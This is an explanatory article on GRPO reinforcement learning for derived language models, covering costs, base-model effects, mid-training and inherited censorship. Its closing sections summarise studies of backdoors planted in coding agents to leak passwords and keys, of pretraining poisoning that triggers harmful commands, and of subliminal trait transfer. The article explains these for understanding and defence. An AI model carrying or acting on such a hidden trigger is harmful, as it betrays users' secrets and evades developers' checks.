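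1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem.
2. The checking program gives each answer a reward, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program turns each reward into an advantage: the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the weights to make the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely, and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely.

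Suppose the model writes 8 answers and 2 are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The two correct answers together have as much weight as the six wrong ones, so the advantages add up to zero.

An earlier algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, needed a second model, typically about as large as the first, to estimate an answer's expected score. GRPO uses the group's mean score instead, which saves the memory the second model would have used.

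| Correct answers out of 8 | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | No update |
| 1 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 8 | 0 | No update | – |

A model learns nothing from a problem it always or never solves. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the strength of the update is proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, so it is greatest when half the answers are correct. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, about 66% of groups of 8 answers will be entirely wrong. On a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured success rates, the model would learn nothing from 44% of groups of 8. Developers therefore need problems of suitable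 difficulty for the model they start from, and some variants of GRPO discard groups in which the answers are all right or all wrong.

When rewards include small marks for style as well as correctness, dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate differences in style. If four of eight correct answers receive a reward of 1.00 and the other four receive 0.99, the standard deviation is 0.005. The advantages are then +1 and −1, as large as if half the answers had been wrong. For this reason, Cursor left out the division when it trained Composer 2.

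#### Clipping and the penalty for drift

Generating answers is slow, so the training program usually makes several updates from one batch. After each update, the batch is a less accurate sample of what the model would now write. GRPO limits how much the model can gain from such old answers. For each token, the program computes the ratio ρ between the token's present probability and its probability when the model wrote it. It then maximises the smaller of two quantities:

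ρ × A and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A

A is the advantage, and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the limits with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2 and a correct answer from the example (A = 1.73), the quantity grows until the token is 20% more likely than before, then stays constant. For a wrong answer, the incentive to reduce a token's probability ends once it has fallen by 20%. DeepSeek found that tight limits blocked learning from too many tokens, so in R1's first reinforcement learning stage it set ε to 10, which allows an elevenfold increase and makes the lower limit irrelevant.

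GRPO also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it was when reinforcement learning began. The program estimates the drift for each token as

P_ref/P − log(P_ref/P) − 1

where P is the model's probability for the token and P_ref is the reference model's. This is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. If the model has doubled a token's probability, the estimate is 0.19, and if it has halved it, 0.31. A coefficient β sets how much the penalty counts.

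The penalty does not necessarily keep a derivative close to its parent. DeepSeek used a β of 0.04 in 2024 but only 0.001 for R1-Zero, and it replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. This slows the model's drift but does not limit how far it can move from its parent. *AgentMath* (2025) omits the penalty to encourage exploration, while Cursor kept one for Composer 2.

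### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek first used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on a 7-billion-weight mathematics model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on 776,000 worked examples. Training with GRPO on about 144,000 questions raised the model's GSM8K score from 82.9% to 88.2%, and its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

In January 2025, DeepSeek showed that the supervised step was not necessary. It trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base. DeepSeek used a short template to instruct the model to reason before answering, and based the rewards only on the correctness of the final answer and the format of the output.

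The January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that training raised the average score on AIME 2024, a demanding American school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 71.0%. The revised version gives 77.9% after training. Taking the most common of many answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, but DeepSeek averaged over 16 attempts at each, and the gain is far too large to be due to chance.

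The training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek had not supplied examples of a model checking its own work. Longer answers with more checking evidently received more rewards, so training made them more likely.

R1-Zero had no fine-tuning examples, but it did have questions with known answers, and its parent's pretraining data presumably included many worked solutions, so the result does not show that a model can learn to reason from nothing. Press reports in January 2025 suggested that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers told the paper's referees that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, according to Scientific American's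 *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. How much this kind of training can achieve also depends on the parent model.

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek returned to the base model and alternated supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The extra stages made the model more pleasant to use but added little to some kinds of problem-solving. When ARC Prize tested both models on its abstract visual puzzles, R1-Zero scored 14% and R1 scored 15%.

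### What ordinary further training costs

Training R1-Zero took about 101,000 Nvidia H800 GPU hours, which DeepSeek valued at $202,000. The full R1 project, including R1-Zero, came to $294,000. Neither figure includes the cost of pretraining the base model.

Smaller parent models are far cheaper to train further. In November 2026, Chung and Du used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 8,552 mathematics problems. The run took 7.3 hours on one RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, and cost $4.71. Accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem version of MATH, rose from 30.2% to 79.9%. Other developers had trained six comparable models from the same parent at an estimated cost of $54 to $1,077 each.

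Part of that gain is probably better consistency rather than new skill. The parent scored 30.2% when it sampled each token at random from its own probabilities, but it scores 50.0% without any further training when it always picks the most likely token.

Chung and Du's program uses 18 GiB of memory for the weights and optimiser, against 113 GiB for the standard method, which also stores a separate copy of the weights for generating answers. The program compresses each update into the few directions that matter most for a layer's inputs. It chooses new directions as training goes on, so unlike an ordinary adapter, it can change the weights in many directions over a whole run. It also stores the rounding error for each 16-bit weight, because updates in reinforcement learning are often so small that rounding would erase them. An AI agent found both techniques after the researchers asked it to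 train a competitive 7-billion-weight model on one card. On four such cards, training Qwen3.8-27B for 100 steps with the same program cost $23.53 and raised its MATH-500 score from 80.8% to 94.3%.

Training runs with longer answers or more complicated tasks need more GPU time. In *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026), training Qwen3-8B to carry out multi-step tasks took about 288 hours of Nvidia H200 time.

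The Cantonese project gives costs for a whole sequence of methods on an open parent, in hours of use of one chip.

| Stage | Main effect | 8 billion weights | 30 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | Local knowledge and vocabulary | 103 (TPU) | 199 (TPU) |
| Merging | Instruction following | 0 | 0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Translation and data-sorting skills | 47 (GPU) | 107 (GPU) |
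| Preference training | Restored the reasoning format | 14 (GPU) | 115 (GPU) |
| Reinforcement learning | Reasoning in Cantonese | 441 (GPU) | 1,256 (GPU) |

For the merging step, Cheng and colleagues subtracted Qwen's base weights from the weights of its post-trained version and added the difference to their Cantonese base model. The merged models followed instructions but reasoned largely in the style of standard written Chinese. In the last stage, the reward for a good answer also depended on whether the model had reasoned in Cantonese and in traditional characters. The larger model finished with a benchmark score of 73.16, about a point below the merged version, but it now reasoned in Cantonese.

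Reinforcement learning used 88% of the smaller Cantonese model's GPU time. It used a much smaller share for the Indian-language model described in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026). That model's main round of continued pretraining covered 974 billion tokens and took about 25,000 GPU-hours, supervised fine-tuning took 17,000, and the final reinforcement learning run took 763. These figures leave out tests, failed runs and retries, so a new project needs more GPU time than its final run uses.

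At the largest scale, Cursor built Composer 2 from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights, by continuing its pretraining on code and then using reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. The model's score rose from 36.0% to 61.3% on Cursor's own benchmark and from 47.3% to 61.7% on Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work. The gain on SWE-bench Multilingual, another public test, is less certain because Composer 2 scored 73.7%, while Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% in Cursor's software but 73.0% in Moonshot's own test.

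## Why the choice of base changes what reinforcement learning achieves

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model learns from answers it writes itself, so the training program can reward a correct answer only after the model has produced one. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of k answers contains at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model's success rate is 1%, a group of 8 answers has a 7.7% chance (1 − 0.99⁸) of containing at least one correct answer. In the other 92% or so of groups, every answer gets a reward of 0 and the model learns nothing from them. At a success rate of 20%, 83% of groups contain at least one correct answer.

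| Success rate before training | Groups of 8 with a success | Groups of 32 with a success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 27.5% |
| 5% | 33.7% | 80.6% |
| 20% | 83.2% | 99.9% |

Larger groups are more likely to contain a success, but only because the model writes more answers, which is the slow part of training. Ordinary test scores can hide large differences in how often base models succeed. Success rates of 1% and 0.01% both look like zero on a short test, but the model with the 1% rate is about a hundred times as likely to produce a group it can learn from.

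The problem is less severe if the reward gives partial credit. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) cites work in which such rewards let models learn from problems they had never solved. With all-or-nothing rewards, successes are especially scarce when the subject or style of reasoning is new to the model, according to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Pretraining therefore affects how much a model can gain from reinforcement learning later.

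### Habits that Qwen had and Llama lacked

Two base models with similar starting scores can improve by very different amounts under reinforcement learning. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with low scores. After the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

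Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the models' answers: checking results, abandoning a failing approach, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before reinforcement learning. Even the much larger Llama-3.1-70B rarely abandoned a failing approach.

To test whether the habits caused the difference, they fine-tuned Llama on a small set of worked examples that showed these habits, then repeated the reinforcement learning. This time Llama matched Qwen. Examples with wrong final answers worked just as well if they showed the same habits. Examples of the same length filled with meaningless placeholders left Llama at about 30–35%, so longer answers alone did not help.

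These examples all came from Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried more general text. They selected mathematical web pages that showed the habits, had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions with reasoning and answers, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of this text. Llama again caught up with Qwen. It improved little with a control set that the same Qwen model had rewritten from pages without the habits, so exposure to Qwen's writing style doesn't explain the gain. The experiment is good evidence that the habits matter, though it tested only one game and models of one size.

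### Random rewards that raised Qwen's scores

If a base model already has useful behaviors, even a poor reward may bring them out. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, replacing the usual reward for correct answers with several worse ones. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
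|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in the answer: each had a 50% chance of a reward | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Training with random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. The same method mostly failed on Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute's OLMo models, whose scores either fell or barely changed.

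Shao and colleagues traced much of Qwen's gain to its existing tendency to write Python code when answering. Before training, the model wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. After training on random rewards, it used code in more than 90% of its answers. Making it begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4% without any training, but the same opening lowered the scores of the Llama and OLMo models.

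Random rewards should raise each token's probability as often as they lower it. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping in GRPO, which limits how far one batch of answers can move a token's probability, upsets this balance. Once the probability leaves the permitted range, clipping blocks updates that would move it further away but allows those that bring it back. With a limit of 20%, a token that starts at a probability of 0.5 can leave its range in either direction. A token that starts at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so it can leave its range only at the bottom and the imbalance can only push it up. Tokens that were already likely become more likely, and in Qwen's case these included the tokens that begin a piece of code.

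When Shao and colleagues removed the clipping, scores rose or fell by chance from run to run, which supports their explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes it, arguing that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, cites evidence that the clipping effect is too small to carry a useful signal and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve. It treats the question as open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

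### Test problems in Qwen's training data

Qwen may also have memorized some of the answers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen also answered 53.6% of the problems correctly from the partial text. It reconstructed none of the problems in LiveMathBench, a newer test. This is strong evidence that Qwen's pretraining text contained many of the MATH-500 problems, often with solutions.

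The results on AIME, the American school mathematics competition, fit this explanation. Given 60% of the text of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the text of 20% of the 2024 problems and none of the 2025 problems. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, random rewards and rewards for wrong answers each raised the model's AIME 2024 score by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, which appeared after the model's training data ended, the flawed rewards changed its score by −0.4 to 4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

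Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps, which no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance, until its usual answers scored higher than its best of 16 attempts before training. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at most, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. They conclude that the earlier gains from random rewards came from memory rather than mathematical strength.

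Wu and colleagues' new test differs from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new, though. Its problems are bare calculations rather than questions in words, and its answers are long decimals, so they had to reward answers that were only close. Later experiments also show that random rewards can help on problems a model has never seen.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied random rewards to checkpoints from different stages of OLMo-2's training. Their test problems were synthetic, so the model cannot have memorised them. Random rewards did little for checkpoints from pretraining, but some runs made large gains when they started from checkpoints from the next stage, which used a smaller, more selective mixture of text. One checkpoint rose from 13.5% to 80.0% in its best run, though the average gain over 16 runs was only 4.5 points. Leaked test problems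 therefore can't fully explain the gains from random rewards, but those gains are far less dependable than the best runs suggest.

The choice of prompt also exaggerates some of the gains. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat format lowers its base models' scores, so part of the apparent progress is the model adapting to that format. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao and colleagues, reports that one irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt. Any claim of better reasoning should meet at least the standard that Chandak, Goel and Prabhu propose: a model trained with reinforcement learning should beat its parent when the parent gets a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training.

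### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. The formula at the start of this section gives pass@k for a single problem.

Suppose a parent model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B.

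| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much better if it gets one attempt, but the parent can solve more of the problems if it gets hundreds.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares Qwen and Llama models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each (k = 1), but their base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

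A model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by faulty reasoning, which could explain such a result. Yue and colleagues therefore read the parent's answers to 25 school arithmetic problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, at least one answer had sound reasoning. Increasing the group size from 8 answers to 32 improved the trained model's pass@k slightly, but the parent still overtook it.

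Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers had a different effect from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on R1's solutions, and the resulting model beat the original at every k that Yue and colleagues tested. Someone with a weak base model may therefore gain more from fine-tuning on good worked solutions than from reinforcement learning.

#### Longer training

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result. ProRL, a 2025 project that trained for longer, reported that it did. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), ProRL claimed that its trained model could solve some problems that the parent model could not, even with extensive sampling.

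In a later comparison that included the second version of ProRL, Yang (2026) found little sign of this. *What Outcome RL Buys* compares 20 published models with the reasoning models they started from, using physics and mathematics problems. It divides each change in pass@1 into three parts: finishing before the token limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the starting model had finished but got wrong in all eight attempts. After subtracting the reverse cases, the last part added at most 2.1 points on any of the four test sets.

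With limits of about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing answers within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. Yang took the problems where the trained models had gained at the 4,000-token limit and gave the parent models 64,000 tokens instead. The parent models' score on those problems rose from 44% to 80%, above the trained models' 68% at the lower limit. For ProRL's second version, the whole physics gain at its training limit came from finishing more answers. Where the parent models already had enough tokens to finish, training mostly improved reliability.

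Eight attempts are too few to show that a parent model cannot solve a problem, but that would tend to inflate the count of new solutions from the trained models. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and only 3.5% of these cases held up after more attempts or a close reading. The main limitation is that all 20 models started from parents that already reasoned at length, which may have left less for training to add.

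#### Evidence for new abilities

The best evidence on the other side comes from small models whose entire training data is known. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a model to shorten strings of letters in an artificial language, applying one rule at a time. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model only for reaching the right final letter, on problems whose ordinary solutions were often too long for its 256-token limit. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of 32 problems on the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterward, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts, because it had learned to combine several rules into one valid step that had never appeared in its training data.

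This is a new method, but it also lets the model finish within the limit, which Yang would count as changed behaviour rather than new knowledge, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Abdulsalam and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits, so the effect is not confined to artificial languages.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, suggest when each side is right. They pretrained models with 100 million weights on arithmetic stories with 2 to 10 operations, then used reinforcement learning on problems of different lengths. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, pass@1 rose but pass@128 did not, as Yue and colleagues had also found. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 by up to 42%, and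 the improvement extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations.

The model also needed to have seen enough of a story's setting during pretraining. If a setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, the gains from reinforcement learning did not carry over to it. At 1% they did, even though the model had seen only the simplest problems in that setting.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning widened the range of problems its model could solve when applied directly to the base model, and narrowed that range only when applied after supervised fine-tuning. This is hard to reconcile with Yue and colleagues, who found narrowing in mathematics when starting from base models. One possible reason is that recent base models have seen many worked answers in pretraining, so they behave partly like fine-tuned models.

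On balance, reinforcement learning can build new methods out of skills the base model already has, but published mathematics models have mostly gained reliability and speed. Those gains matter in practice because an answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts is of little use to someone who cannot recognise it.

### Preparing a weak parent

If a base model responds poorly to reinforcement learning, a developer can train it further first, a step researchers often call mid-training. This is usually continued pretraining on text chosen to prepare the model for later stages.

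In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) first applied reinforcement learning directly to two base models, as DeepSeek had done for R1-Zero. Qwen2.5-3B improved on every measure. Llama-3.2-3B tended to give its final answer immediately and then repeat itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit, and its scores hardly rose.

Wang and colleagues then trained copies of Llama on 20 billion tokens of different mathematical text. One carefully filtered collection of web pages led to large gains in the later reinforcement learning, while another, FineMath-4plus, added little and left the repetition in place. Long worked solutions helped further but made training unstable. Short ones helped only if the mixture also contained about 1% instruction-following data.

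The final Llama models were trained on 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, then on 20 billion with more worked reasoning. After reinforcement learning, they performed about as well as Qwen2.5 models of the same size on 14 mathematics benchmarks. Gandhi and colleagues had needed only 8.3 million tokens, less than 1/25,000 as much, to close the gap on Countdown. A small amount of text can evidently establish a few habits for one game, but far more was needed to compete across the mathematics benchmarks.

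Mid-training can also be a better use of limited computation than more reinforcement learning. In arithmetic experiments by Zhang and colleagues, splitting the same amount of computation between the two beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) explains that mid-training supplies missing skills, and reinforcement learning combines and strengthens them.

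The right kind of mid-training depends on the base model. According to *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), reinforcement learning during mid-training helped both Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B-Base, but supervised mid-training made the Qwen model worse, presumably because Alibaba had already trained it on plenty of similar material.

A higher score before reinforcement learning does not reliably show that the preparation has worked. Cursor found that its better-prepared models earned more reward later, but *ReMiT* (2026) warns that a stronger base does not necessarily produce a stronger final model. Wang and colleagues found that useful mid-training often made little difference to the base model's scores. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, two OLMo checkpoints each solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems, yet after the same training with correct rewards, the best run from one reached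 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. A short trial of reinforcement learning is therefore a better test of a starting model than its benchmark score. Zhang and colleagues also recommend training on problems that the model usually fails but solves at least once in many attempts, and selecting them again as the model improves.

### What a result on one family can show

An experiment on one base model can show that a method works on that model and what resources it takes. It can also compare two methods fairly if both start from the same weights and use the same prompts, problems and token limits. But it can't show that the method will work on other models, or that the model learned its current behavior from the reward.

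Much of the research on reinforcement learning uses Qwen, which is also the most common parent of new derivatives. Shao and colleagues tested two published methods on ten models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. One method rewards agreement with the model's own most common answer, and the other trains on a single example. Both worked consistently on Qwen but often gave no gain on Llama and OLMo. In the 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues say large gains on Qwen need not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

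The $4.71 training run described in the previous section used the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and tested it on MATH-500, so its large gain is weak evidence of new mathematical skill. Comparing the trained model with one trained on random rewards and with the original model given a good prompt, and testing on problems written after Qwen2.5-Math-7B's release, would show how much of the gain came from the reward. Repeating the run on a second model family would show whether the gain depends on Qwen.

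Even a model that learns its training problems may not improve on new ones. In *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026), an OLMo model learned its training problems about as well as Llama and Qwen models did. The Llama and Qwen models also improved on new problems, but the OLMo model did not.

Failures on a single model family are just as easy to misread. Llama-3.2-3B did badly under a method that worked well on Qwen, but the same method worked on Llama after Wang and colleagues changed the model's earlier training data.

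## What a derived model inherits, and how its origin is traced

A derived model tends to keep its parent's knowledge and behaviour unless its new training data conflicts with them. Most of what it keeps is useful, such as grammar and general knowledge. It can also inherit censorship of subjects a government forbids or, in principle, harmful behaviour planted in the parent.

### Political refusals and slants

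China requires public chatbot services in the country to uphold "socialist core values", and a 2024 standard includes a test in which a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, measured how much of the resulting behavior remained in four models that Japanese companies had built from Qwen. They asked 25 open models 300 questions in Chinese from a test set written for these rules, and counted the answers that contained stock phrases of refusal or reservation.

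| Models | Answers with a refusal or reservation |
|---|---|
| 17 Chinese models, average | 40.7% |
| Japanese derivative A | 0% |
| Japanese derivative B | 0% |
| Japanese derivative C | 11.0% |
| Japanese derivative D | 35.7% |
| 4 Llama models, average | 5.8% |

Derivative C called Taiwan an inseparable part of China, and derivative D called the Uyghur independence movement illegal and violent. The Japanese companies had continued pretraining all four models on Japanese text, so that step alone can't explain why two lost the refusals and two kept them.

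Ito and Takaguchi withheld the derivatives' names, so each one cannot be compared with its parent. The Qwen models they tested refused between 29.7% and 67% of the questions, so derivative D may have kept about half of its parent's refusals or all of them. Some of the questions are also requests for help spreading false information, which a model from any country might refuse, and one Llama 2 model refused 21.3% of the set.

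Counting refusals misses answers that are fluent but slanted. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-4B refused none of 16 sensitive questions but received the worst score, 5, for steering its answers towards the Chinese government's account. Its answers about comparable Western events were neutral. For the China Media Project report *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including some built on Chinese parents, and found slanted answers from every company. The slant persisted even in versions of DeepSeek's model that other developers had modified to stop it refusing. The study is qualitative, so it doesn't measure how often the slant survives. Ito and Takaguchi read the answers of derivatives A and B and found less of the slant there too.

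Models that learn only from a Chinese model's answers, without starting from its weights, seem to inherit much less of its censorship. *R1dacted* (2025) tested the six Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's answers. They censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of 10,030 English prompts that R1 had censored. DeepSeek's 800,000 training examples were mostly mathematics and code, so they presumably contained few censored answers. A model trained on such answers can easily learn to censor. When the researchers added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples, a Qwen model censored 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan.

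*Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a similar result from CTGT, a small AI company in San Francisco. CTGT trained a model for financial reasoning on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. When both models were given a question about the detention of Uyghurs, the DeepSeek model's output denied that there was evidence of camps, while the output of CTGT's model described "internment-type facilities". CTGT tested only one pair of models.

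### Behaviour planted in the parent

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called a trigger. US officials worry that Chinese models contain backdoors, but Albergotti notes that nobody has produced solid evidence of one. Measurements of backdoors come from experiments in which researchers planted the behaviour themselves.

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave three Qwen coding models a backdoor that made them leak passwords and keys. They then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer would, with supervised fine-tuning on successful programming sessions followed by reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

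| Weights in the parent | Backdoor worked at first | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Each figure comes from 100 test inputs, so one percentage point represents a single answer. The developer's data did not contain the trigger, and neither stage directly penalised the hidden behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning evidently overwrote most of it as a side effect, while reinforcement learning left the remainder almost unchanged. In one variation of the test, with the trigger near the start of the task, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. The rate after both stages can also exceed 20%. It was 76% when Zhan and colleagues prepared the 7-billion-weight parent specifically to resist later training.

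The planted behaviour was sometimes poorly hidden. The clean 30-billion-weight model solved 33.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a test of software repair, but the backdoored version solved only 6.7%. A developer who compared the model's score with the published one would have noticed the drop. The smaller models showed no such loss.

A backdoor can also enter earlier, through the pretraining text. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained small models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were planted documents, and then post-trained them on clean data. When the trigger was ordinary text, the 4-billion-weight model produced the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests, compared with 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of symbols. These figures are not comparable with the single-attempt results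 in the previous experiment, because a command that appears in only 8% of independent attempts has a 93% chance (1 − 0.92³²) of appearing at least once in 32.

General benchmarks would not have revealed this backdoor, because the models containing it scored within one point of clean ones. A developer who tested only the base model could also have missed it, since the base models rarely produced the command before supervised fine-tuning taught them the chat format. With the ordinary trigger, the effect grew with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion weights to 92.7% at 4 billion. Nobody has repeated the experiment on a model as large as those most companies use.

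### Subliminal learning

A trait can also pass from one model to another through data that has nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with several open models:

1. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as wolves, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
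2. They discarded any output that contained more than numbers and separators, and kept 10,000 examples.
3. They fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on these numbers.
4. They asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on the wolf-loving teacher's numbers, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% with Qwen's default system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation). When the system prompt in both training and testing identified the model as ChatGPT, the figure reached 97.9%.

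This result generally required the student to have the same system prompt as during training. After training with Qwen's default prompt, it mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of answers when the prompt was empty. The earlier 50.4% came from an adapter of rank 32. The figure was 20.8% at rank 8, which Cloud and colleagues had used, and the effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained every weight. A love of dolphins did not transfer at any rank, and Llama 3.1 showed no effect.

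A little calculus suggests why teacher and student need the same starting model. Suppose both start from the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount d. On any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about Jd, where J is a matrix of how much each output changes when each weight changes. A small training step that makes the student's output more like the teacher's moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

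d · (JᵀJd) = |Jd|²

Because a square cannot be negative, the student moves partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it, whatever the input is about. If a small training step towards loving wolves produced d, then moving in the same direction makes the student favour wolves too. If the student starts from a different model, its J is different, and the overlap is as likely to be negative as positive. The argument is exact only for very small steps, and it assumes that the teacher's weights have changed. The teacher in the wolf experiment had only an instruction, so the argument is at best an approximation there.

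Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an artifact of adapter settings and an unstable way to pass on behaviour. That is only partly reassuring, because adapters are the most common kind of derivative on Hugging Face. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models. The risk is greatest when a developer uses a model, such as one of the Qwen models, to write training data for a copy of the same model. R1 started from a different model than its Qwen and Llama students did, so subliminal learning would not be expected to have passed its censorship to them.

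### One family, many derivatives

Qwen was the parent of 69% of new derivatives in February 2026. Derivatives on Hugging Face start from at least 271 different Qwen models. A flaw in one of these affects only the models that descend from it, but a flaw in data that Alibaba reuses could turn up in many.

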